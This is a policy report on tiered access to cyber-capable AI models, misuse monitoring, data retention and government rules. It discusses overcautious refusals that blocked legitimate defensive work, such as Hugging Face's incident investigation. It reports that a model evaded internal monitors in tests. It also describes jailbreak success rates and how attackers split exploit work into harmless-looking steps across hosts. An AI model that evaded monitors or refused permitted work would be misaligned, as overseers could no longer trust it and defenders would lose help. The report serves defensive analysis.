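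A contract doesn't prevent an agent from acting outside its permitted scope. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risks from misalignment as well as misuse. OpenAI advises customers to isolate agents that use these models, specify which systems they may access, and use a mode of its Codex programming tool that reviews risky actions before they run. Most of this is advice, so the protection depends on customers following it.

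Limits on quantity get the least attention in the published rules. Anthropic caps the number of people in its two higher tiers. An organisation that exceeds its cap in the Console, Anthropic's API dashboard, loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. But a single person can run a hundred agents, so a cap on people doesn't limit how much they use the model. A host could give newly approved customers a low usage limit and raise it after a month of normal use, which would limit the damage from a mistaken approval without slowing most defenders much.

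### OpenAI: Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI later added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reported in April that the scheme was growing from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer total.

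In August, OpenAI offered approved defenders two tiers under the name Daybreak. *Daybreak Blue* removes the outer filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, for work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking patches. *Daybreak Red* provides models specially trained for security work, including exploit validation. OpenAI measured how often each version completed requests for advanced cyber work, such as developing exploit chains and bypassing logins:

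| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These rates mainly measure how willing the models are to comply, although CyberScoop describes them as rates of success. Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench with its usual limit of 300 turns. So Sol has the skill and will use it in some settings, but it refuses most of the requests in OpenAI's test even after OpenAI removes the filters. Red access raises the rates because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less.

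A company hosting GLM-5.3 can't rely on the same second barrier, because the model's built-in refusals are weak. A customer who gets past the company's filters may already be close to Red access. The company therefore has to enforce nearly all of its access tiers with controls outside the model.

Individuals and organisations can apply for either Daybreak tier. OpenAI verifies their identity, restricts what they may do and monitors their use. Since 1 September, it has required hardware security keys for individual accounts. Government users have a separate tier for approved missions and may not use it for offensive operations. OpenAI has given CAISI and AISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber so they can test its abilities and safeguards.

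Security companies can reach many more defenders by putting the models into their own products. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a partner programme for doing so, and CyberScoop reported in August that the programme included 16 major security providers. OpenAI says a prospective partner applies, discusses its product with the company, and builds the product and its safeguards with help from OpenAI's engineers.

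OpenAI went further when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. It limited the most powerful cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI has evidently also continued its separate line of security models, since a results table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes a "GPT-6 Cyber".

### Anthropic: Glasswing, Fable and Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic began with a much smaller group. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits across the project.

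In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they all meet the criterion that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The criterion favours software that many others depend on, so a local hospital would struggle to qualify, even if it badly needed help.

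Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members of Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

A week after the expansion, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and Glasswing members got Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building an exploit chain, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, because Anthropic would rather refuse too much than miss an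 attack.

Users lose little outside the restricted fields under this arrangement. On a test of scientific research by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 75.3%. The arrangement also suits a host with one set of weights, because the host can apply different filters to different customers without training a second model.

On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three. Each includes Mythos models, starting with Mythos 5.1:

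| Tier | What it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and validating vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 |

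Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move to this tier without new approval for current models. Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain off limits in every tier. Anthropic hasn't said how many people or organisations are in the new programme.

The rules were still changing in December. In October, Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for products built on the verified models. By early December, it was accepting defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not products that let customers write their own prompts.

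### Z.ai: a programme without published criteria

Z.ai's trusted-access programme for GLM-5.3 reserves sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners, according to eWeek.

Hugging Face's demonstration copy of Z.ai's partnership form lists no admission criteria. Z.ai doesn't appear to have published the number of members, the exact functions they receive or the grounds for removal. Without these details, a defender can't tell in advance whether to apply, and another host couldn't copy the scheme.

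Because the weights are public, Z.ai can deny rejected users only tools, support or a less restricted API. The scheme would be more effective if Z.ai kept a stronger, unpublished version for its partners, but nothing it has announced shows that it does.

### One request at three levels

Suppose a volunteer maintains an open-source library that reads image files. A stranger reports that a malformed image makes the library write past the end of a buffer. The volunteer asks a model to prove that an attacker could exploit this, because she has forty other reports and wants to know which are urgent.

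"Prove" could mean that the model explains how the bad write happens, produces an image that crashes the library, or builds one that runs a command of the attacker's choice. Only the last fully proves the danger, but an attacker could use that same image.

| Who asks | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous or unverified user | An explanation and a patch, but probably no exploit | Much the same, with filters that may block even defensive work |
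| Verified individual developer | Defense Access, which covers validating the flaw | Blue for finding flaws and checking the patch, or Red for exploit validation if OpenAI approves her |
| Vetted security team | Red Team Access, which covers building the exploit | Red, which covers exploit validation |

At the lowest level, what a user can do depends on the model. Fable 5 treated searching for vulnerabilities as ambiguous and blocked it. Opus 5, a less restricted public model, may search source code for flaws, but its filters block requests to write exploits and pass them to the older Opus 4.8, according to SecurityWeek. Source-code search might be enough for the maintainer. If the explanation shows that outsiders control both the length and the contents of the bad write, she can treat the flaw as serious and fix it without waiting for an exploit.

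As a verified individual, she should get further with Anthropic, but how far is unclear. Defense Access includes vulnerability validation, while exploit development requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. An image that overwrites one chosen value falls somewhere between a crashing image, which is clearly validation, and an exploit that gets past modern protections, which is clearly development. Anthropic also warns that its filters may still block permitted work. At OpenAI, she could apply for Red as an individual. Blue's 2% completion rate doesn't predict how often it would complete her requests, because OpenAI's test used more advanced ones.

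A security team with Red Team Access could build the full exploit. The team's ordinary approval covers independent research that ends in coordinated disclosure, so it could investigate her library on its own initiative. If she hired the team, it would need separate approval from Anthropic because it would be working for a client.

To help verify a user who says she owns a software project, a host could give her a random code and ask her to add it to the project's repository, which a stranger couldn't do. Anthropic's published requirements for individuals include identity documents and a description of the work, but no such test.

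However, owning the code doesn't make the exploit safe. Her library may run inside thousands of other people's programs, and an exploit for it works against every copy that lacks the fix. A host can rely much more on ownership when the code is a company's own website, because an exploit for code that runs nowhere else threatens only the company that asked for it.

The host could also run the exploit on an isolated copy of her library and give her only the result, such as confirmation that the exploit ran a command. She would learn that the flaw is urgent without receiving the exploit. An attacker who asked the same question would learn that the flaw was worth pursuing, but would still have to do the harder work of writing the exploit.

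### Defenders outside the schemes

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had only about 200 members. The October tiers are far more open, but an independent researcher still can't get Red Team Access from Anthropic, even with a long record of published vulnerabilities. A new firm without a CVE credit or accreditation has to wait until its registration is a year old.

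Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

Some defenders can be refused access because of the country they are in, and better evidence can't solve that. Anthropic can ban accounts that connect from unsupported locations, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists an organisation's legal environment among the reasons for refusing it, along with the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access. It also says Anthropic will be more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It is reasonable to worry that a government might seize a tool, but these restrictions can also exclude hospitals under that government,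 which face the same criminals as hospitals elsewhere.

Even approved users can lose access suddenly. On 12 June, a US export order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the security industry's frustration. Public access returned on 1 July. A defender with a downloaded open-weight model could have kept using it throughout.

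The companies' best reply is that most defenders need fixes more than they need a model that writes exploits. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only a particular output, such as a patch. Business customers can use Claude Security to have Mythos scan their code without direct access to the model. Anthropic also set up a fund with $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. According to TestingCatalog, OpenAI's Patch the Planet covers more than 30 open-source projects, including Python and cURL, and engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check the findings and write patches for the maintainers.

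This works well for someone like the image library's maintainer. It is much less useful to an incident responder who has found strange files on a server at midnight and needs to ask her own questions. Quick verification can help her. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. That is one early case, but Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access also suggests that fast approval is possible. Incident responders would benefit from applying before an incident occurs.

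Price can also exclude people, and for a volunteer it may matter more than the application form. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, about six times as much as GLM-5.3, and $40 per million output tokens, about nine times as much.

### Companies as gatekeepers

Central banks and intelligence agencies mounted emergency responses to Mythos while Anthropic decided who could use it, according to the title of an article by Mozur and Satariano (2026) listed in *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory*. A bank that Anthropic left out had to defend itself with weaker tools than a competitor with access. Glasswing's launch partners also included security companies, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose rivals had an obvious interest in the same access.

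Somebody has to decide who can use these models, and releasing them to everyone would also have been a decision, one that helped attackers too. That justifies Anthropic and OpenAI in restricting access, but not in doing so without outside scrutiny. Neither company appears to publish its rejection rate or let applicants appeal to anyone independent. Anthropic's published criteria improve on the invitation-only start of Glasswing, because applicants can at least see what evidence to collect.

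Government involvement doesn't make the choice of who gets access neutral, because a European power company that applies for Specialized Access has to satisfy an American company working with the American government. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals, although it would need expertise in attacks and the trust of competing companies.

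### Stolen, lent and misused access

Verification makes an approved account more valuable to steal. If a thief takes an API key that its owner replaces every seven days, the key will work for another three and a half days on average. If nobody notices, the thief could make about 3,400 attempts in that time with a hundred simultaneous runs of the size priced earlier.

Anthropic is therefore phasing out such keys. From 15 December, Defense Access no longer permits them, and customers' programs must prove their identity to get temporary credentials. If a stolen credential lasted an hour, the thief could complete at most about 40 attempts. But someone who controls the customer's computer can keep requesting new credentials, so the change protects better against a leaked key than against a full break-in.

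Anthropic will also require logins that resist phishing. With a hardware key, for example, a fake login page can't capture anything that works on the real one. OpenAI's hardware keys for individual accounts protect against phishing in the same way.

None of this stops an approved user from running a friend's request and passing on the answer. OpenAI forbids customers to share or sell their access or the capabilities it provides, and requires them to cover its losses if a breach of the terms leads to third-party claims. This liability should deter companies with assets, but it has little effect on someone who expects to disappear.

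An insider doesn't need a stolen credential, and identity checks can't detect an approved user who later decides to misuse their access. If one approved user in a thousand did so each year, a full Red Team group of 75 would have a 7% chance of at least one case a year, and 200 such groups would average 15 cases a year. The caps keep each group small, and Anthropic requires data retention by default so that it can look for misuse.

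OpenAI says in its application form that it doesn't expect verification to prevent all misuse. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many verified accounts have been suspended or used by thieves, or how often approved users have attacked someone. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether verified users misuse the models less than everyone else, or by how much.

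## Detecting and blocking misuse on a hosted service

A host may verify a customer only once, but the customer can then send requests for years. The host therefore also has to monitor how people use the model, to detect stolen accounts and approved users who turn to crime. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of checks for this.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a customer without special access gives Astra the source code of a program that turns documents into preview images. He asks for a document that would make the program run a command of his choice.

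Astra itself may refuse a request. It can consider the request and the conversation before it, but it cannot verify who the customer is or why they are asking. OpenAI trained Astra to resist *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. For accounts it considers risky, OpenAI also uses a stricter setting in which Astra refuses most dual-use requests.

If Astra starts to answer, OpenAI's classifiers can check the answer as well as the request. This helps because an innocent-looking request can lead to a dangerous answer. A fast classifier picks out conversations about sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity. A second model then compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high. OpenAI uses this check to block users outside the trusted-access scheme from developing exploit chains or using agents to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale.

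In some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on Astra's *activations*, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. If a classifier flags likely harmful output, the customer receives no more text until the second model has checked it. OpenAI trains separate classifiers for each model because the activation patterns differ. A company hosting GLM-5.3 could train its own because it holds the weights, but a service that only relays requests could not.

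Anthropic often responds to a flag by switching to a weaker model. Willison (2026) quotes its announcement that flagged cyber and biology requests to Fable 5 visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Fallback reduces the harm of a mistaken flag, because the customer still gets an answer, but it doesn't detect any more misuse. An attacker can also use the visible switch to learn where the limits are. Anthropic initially hid a similar restriction on requests about developing advanced language models, because a visible safeguard has to withstand such probing and takes longer to build. After an outcry, it apologised and promised to make the restriction visible.

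A monitor that follows the whole session can use the order and results of the agent's actions. Reading a settings file and logging in to a storage system are both ordinary, but finding a password in the file and using it on a system the customer never mentioned is more suspicious. OpenAI's newest monitor looks for agents that exceed their instructions, and it can pause or end the conversation. It checks Astra's written reasoning along with its actions, although Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors in tests that instructed it to. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent.

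Account-level checks also consider the customer's history. A customer who requests one exploit may just be curious, but forty requests in a month for exploits of different companies' software deserve a closer look. OpenAI watches for repeated attempts at exploit chaining, among other patterns. It can respond by increasing its monitoring, blocking more requests, inviting the customer to apply for trusted access, or suspending the account. A company that serves its own users through the API can label each request with a user identifier, which lets OpenAI act against one user instead of the whole company.

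A human reviewer can look for information outside the service. She can check whether the customer's company exists and ask the customer for proof of permission to test the program. If the answers don't satisfy her, she can suspend the account and report the case to the target or the police. Anthropic has both banned and reported accounts for misuse, according to CBS News. A report to the target can settle whether the test was authorized, which no software can do, because the system's owner knows whether they agreed to it.

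### Why exploit work is hard to classify

GLM-5.2 evidently based its refusals on stated intent, which an attacker can leave out. CAISI gave each of 30 requests a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many cyber requests are dual-use without one. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make the model's answers less detailed. The ten ExploitBench tasks that it never refused had no stated malicious purpose.

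A classifier that blocks all exploit work would stop attackers, but it would also stop maintainers who use this work to tell which bug reports are urgent.

An attacker can also divide a chain into steps that each look ordinary, as GTG-1002 did. A programmer might ask a model to explain a crash one day, list the files that an account can read the next, and write a login script the day after, but together these requests could make up most of an attack. OpenAI's threat model covers users who combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. Following the whole sequence helps detect such attacks, but an incident responder retracing an intrusion may go through the same steps in the same order.

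### A few attackers among many customers

Even a very accurate detector flags mostly innocent accounts when attackers are rare. In the invented example below, the detector catches 99% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. In the right-hand column, the host opens exploit features only to verified accounts and runs the detector on those accounts.

| | All accounts | Verified accounts |
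|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Malicious accounts | 100 | 50 |
| Malicious accounts flagged | 99 | 49.5 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 9,999 | 199.5 |
| Total flagged | 10,098 | 249 |
| Malicious share of those flagged | 1% | 20% |
| Time to review them at 15 minutes each | 2,525 hours | 62 hours |

A host that banned everyone flagged in the left-hand column would lose almost 10,000 honest customers to stop 99 attackers. For half of the flagged accounts to be malicious, the detector could flag only about one innocent account in 10,000.

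The malicious share of flagged accounts rises to 20% because attackers make up one in 400 of the verified accounts, compared with one in 10,000 of all accounts. The higher share does not show that verification works well. If verification had let in only two attackers, the detector would flag about 202 accounts and only 1% of them would be malicious, yet the host would be much safer.

The more dependable benefit of access tiers is that the host has far fewer cases to review and knows more about each one. If a company has said it wants to test its own website, a reviewer can check whether its agents are working on that website. For the other 980,000 accounts, the host can block exploit work without guessing anyone's purpose. The 50 attackers among them can still misuse the model in other ways, but they have to get past the block to build exploits with it.

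Monitoring in turn catches stolen or misused approvals, and verification makes a suspension harder to evade.

A host can also reduce false alarms without identity checks by checking flagged accounts a second time. If the second check keeps 90% of the malicious accounts and 5% of the innocent ones, the 10,098 flagged accounts drop to about 589, of which 15% are malicious. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but in practice both may mistakenly flag a professional penetration tester.

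### How well the safeguards work

OpenAI tested how often its models resist harmful requests and how often they complete legitimate security work:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks refused by the model alone | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Proof-of-concept exploits completed, ordinary access | 5% | 2.4% |
| Proof-of-concept exploits completed, Daybreak Blue | 90% | 92% |
| Red-team tasks completed, ordinary access | 8% | 7.4% |
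| Red-team tasks completed, Daybreak Blue | 66% | 76.9% |

The first row somewhat overstates Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, because OpenAI's attack models had designed the ones in this test to defeat earlier models. Half of the jailbreaks came from an attack model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra's result isn't just memorisation. About one jailbreak in twelve still worked, and an attacker can keep trying, so OpenAI puts other checks around the model.

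OpenAI also tested Astra with those checks in place. Known cyber jailbreaks produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench. OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks, found some that got Astra to help with exploit development, and then added defences against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI is reporting on its own product here, but the testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI's staff could read Astra's reasoning, and the outside companies could see which layer had blocked an attempt.

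Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of prohibited request. It tries to make such jailbreaks very hard to develop and relies on monitoring to catch those that succeed.

The second and third rows show most clearly how restricting access hinders honest users. A maintainer with ordinary access who asks Astra to prove that a flaw is exploitable will almost never get a proof. With Daybreak Blue, she probably would. Astra with Blue still completed only 3.5% of the requests in OpenAI's separate test of more advanced cyber work, so the tier allows much of what defenders need but does not remove all limits.

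Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic's safeguards trigger a fallback in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. That figure covers biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity, and doesn't separate correct flags from mistakes. At 4%, a service with a million sessions a day would have 40,000 fallbacks, most of which probably wouldn't come from attackers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, which suggests that many had been unnecessary. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a similar figure for cybersecurity.

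False flags can also affect people who do no security work. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop unrelated tasks, including long agent runs, Axios reports. A false flag eight hours into a run disrupts a customer's work much more than a refused question does. In some products, users can review what the agent did and decide whether it should continue.

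### Hugging Face's refused requests

When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, closed models refused to help. Its investigators wanted a model to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruding agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this meant submitting real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the servers that controlled the agents, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests.

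The company did not name the models at first. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so the attack data and the stolen credentials in it never left the company. The model helped the investigators establish the timeline, list the credentials that the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours what would usually take days.

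SANS, a security training organisation, considers the refusals a more important lesson than the break-in. Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion, saying that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models and advising defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. This is good advice for a company with suitable hardware, but companies without it would still depend on a host.

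Hugging Face shared its feedback with the providers. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, mainly changed what its agents can do. It trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests and respect restrictions more reliably, and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. It also planned to offer Astra through Daybreak Blue to expand defensive use. In October, Anthropic opened its Defense Access tier, which covers the kind of work its models had refused. It doesn't appear to have presented the tier as a response to Hugging Face's case, but approved investigators should now face fewer refusals.

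### Monitoring and zero-retention contracts

A host has to keep some record of use to find a pattern that develops over weeks. But many business customers sign *zero data retention* contracts, under which the host doesn't store their prompts and answers. A bank may need such a contract to meet its legal duties, and a security team may not want anyone else to hold details of its unpatched flaws.

A host can still screen each request under such a contract, but it can't review past requests, for example to find earlier uses of a jailbreak it has just discovered. It could delete the text and keep a risk score for each account, but a reviewer could not then check whether the score was fair.

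When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it required 30 days of data retention for all customers, including those who reached the model through other companies' services. The rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Forrester reports that Anthropic promised not to train on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many companies, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept.

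Anthropic changed its data retention policy less than three months after the launch, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Under its new scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's automated system checks the data and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic planned to introduce the scheme in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention for internal applications.

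The scheme should work well against a rogue employee or a stolen account at an honest company, because the company wants to catch them too. It is weaker if the company itself is the attacker, since its own staff would review the evidence. An attack spread over two customers would also leave part of its record in each customer's storage, so detecting it depends largely on whether Anthropic's system can connect the two parts. Limiting the exemption to selected customers reduces both risks.

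In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which CX Today describes as a way to monitor for misuse without retaining prompts and outputs. The Astra system card describes some of the difficulties. OpenAI can't always give a customer with zero retention a detailed explanation of why it stopped a conversation, which makes a mistake harder to challenge. Some API requests also carry no lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI's system for monitoring agents still checks these requests but can't join them into one session or pause the work automatically.

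### Work spread over several hosts

Even a host that logs everything has records only of its own service. An attacker could use one company's model to study a program, another's to write the exploit, and a private copy of GLM-5.3 for anything both refuse. Each company would have records of only a fragment, which might look like ordinary programming, and no host would have a record of the work done on the private copy. The attacker Unit 42 investigated had set up access to models from several companies, although he mainly used one.

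Hosts could close part of this gap by telling each other about misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Small hosts and Chinese developers don't appear to belong to it. Hosts also appear to have no public system for routinely warning each other about customers they have banned.

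Most of the known sharing is less formal, as when Unit 42 took its findings to OpenAI. Such reports help only if the recipient acts on them. The security company Mindgard alerted Moonshot to a jailbreak it had found for one of Moonshot's Kimi models, but had received no reply by the time CBS News published its story.

A shared list of banned customers would be risky while detectors make so many mistakes. In the example of a million accounts, a host that shared every flag would give its competitors the names of almost 10,000 innocent people. A wrongly accused penetration tester could lose access to every major model at once, with no obvious place to appeal. Hosts would do less harm by sharing only cases that a person had confirmed, and by starting with technical evidence such as the addresses of an attacker's servers. A host that had kept its logs could then search them for the same servers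 and decide for itself whether to act.

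## What governments require of developers and hosts

Hosts carry out most of these checks by choice. No law in the EU, the United States or China appears to require a company to pass a review of a model's hacking ability before hosting it. China comes closest by requiring a security assessment for public AI services, but that assessment mainly covers content.

| | Duties on developers | Duties on hosts | Must a host pass a review of exploit abilities? |
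|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding: evaluate, secure and report on models with systemic risk | Binding: secure their own systems | No |
| US, federal | Voluntary: testing before release | Binding: export rules and criminal law | No |
| US, states | Binding: publish safety plans and report incidents | None specific to hosting | No |
| China | Binding: report flaws in their own products | Binding: security assessment for public services | No, the assessment is mainly about content |

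### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the *provider*, which is usually the developer. If a model carries "systemic risk", Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce the risks. The provider must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These duties have been binding since August 2025. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists cyberattacks among the risks to assess. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the criteria for systemic risk, but it doesn't need approval to release the model.

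The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common estimate of that total is six times the number of parameters active for each token, times the number of training tokens. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters, and Z.ai reported training it on 28.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. GLM-5.3 may therefore be below the threshold, unless Z.ai's later training added a lot of computation. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, but it doesn't appear to have done so for GLM-5.3.

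Below that line, the Act exempts open-source models from some of the documentation requirements. The Commission's 2025 guidelines deny this exemption to models whose licences have restrictions that depend on the number of users. Z.ai's threshold depends on revenue, but the same reasoning would probably apply, so GLM-5.3 may have lost the exemption because of the review clause.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An order to withdraw GLM-5.3 could end Z.ai's own service in Europe, but it wouldn't delete the copies other people already have.

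A host that serves an unmodified model under the developer's name is probably not its provider, though no court appears to have ruled on this. A host that modifies the model can become a provider. The Commission's guidelines, which don't bind courts, suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning GLM-5.3 on ten billion tokens would take roughly a thousandth of that amount, and removing its refusals could take even less. Compute is a poor measure of a modification's effect on misuse, since a host could strip out the model's safeguards and still not be its provider under this test.

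NIS2, the EU's directive on network security, requires cloud companies to manage risks to their systems and to give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Like ISO 27001, it mainly concerns keeping intruders out of a host's own systems.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

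All of this is voluntary. Under Section 3(c), the section doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that an earlier draft included a 90-day review and that many AI companies preferred a shorter one.

CAISI had already arranged to test some models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so later, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Z.ai isn't among them, and CAISI published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release.

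The new testing framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* cites unnamed people who said White House officials told American AI companies this at a closed meeting on 4 August. Testing before release would be most useful for these models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. But the US government has no easy way to make a Chinese developer hand over unpublished weights, and American testers can download them on the day of release.

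On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the three largest American clouds, were not among the six.

### The directive of 12 June

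Ten days after the order ruled out mandatory licensing for releases, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and didn't explain the security concern in detail. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The ban included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

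This kind of notice, which lawyers call an *is-informed letter*, privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department often uses such letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

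The legal basis is disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter, a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and controls on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Both depend on treating API access as an export, although API customers receive the model's answers and not the model itself. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but no ruling on the question appears to be public.

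On 26 June, Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. It ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions even after Fable returned, and that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register.

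OpenAI also accepted some government control over which customers it serves. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the government could approve every customer for GPT-5.6, while the National Law Review mentions only "certain customers".

The government could therefore control access to a hosted model without passing a law for that purpose. The directive took effect within hours because Anthropic controlled all access to its models.

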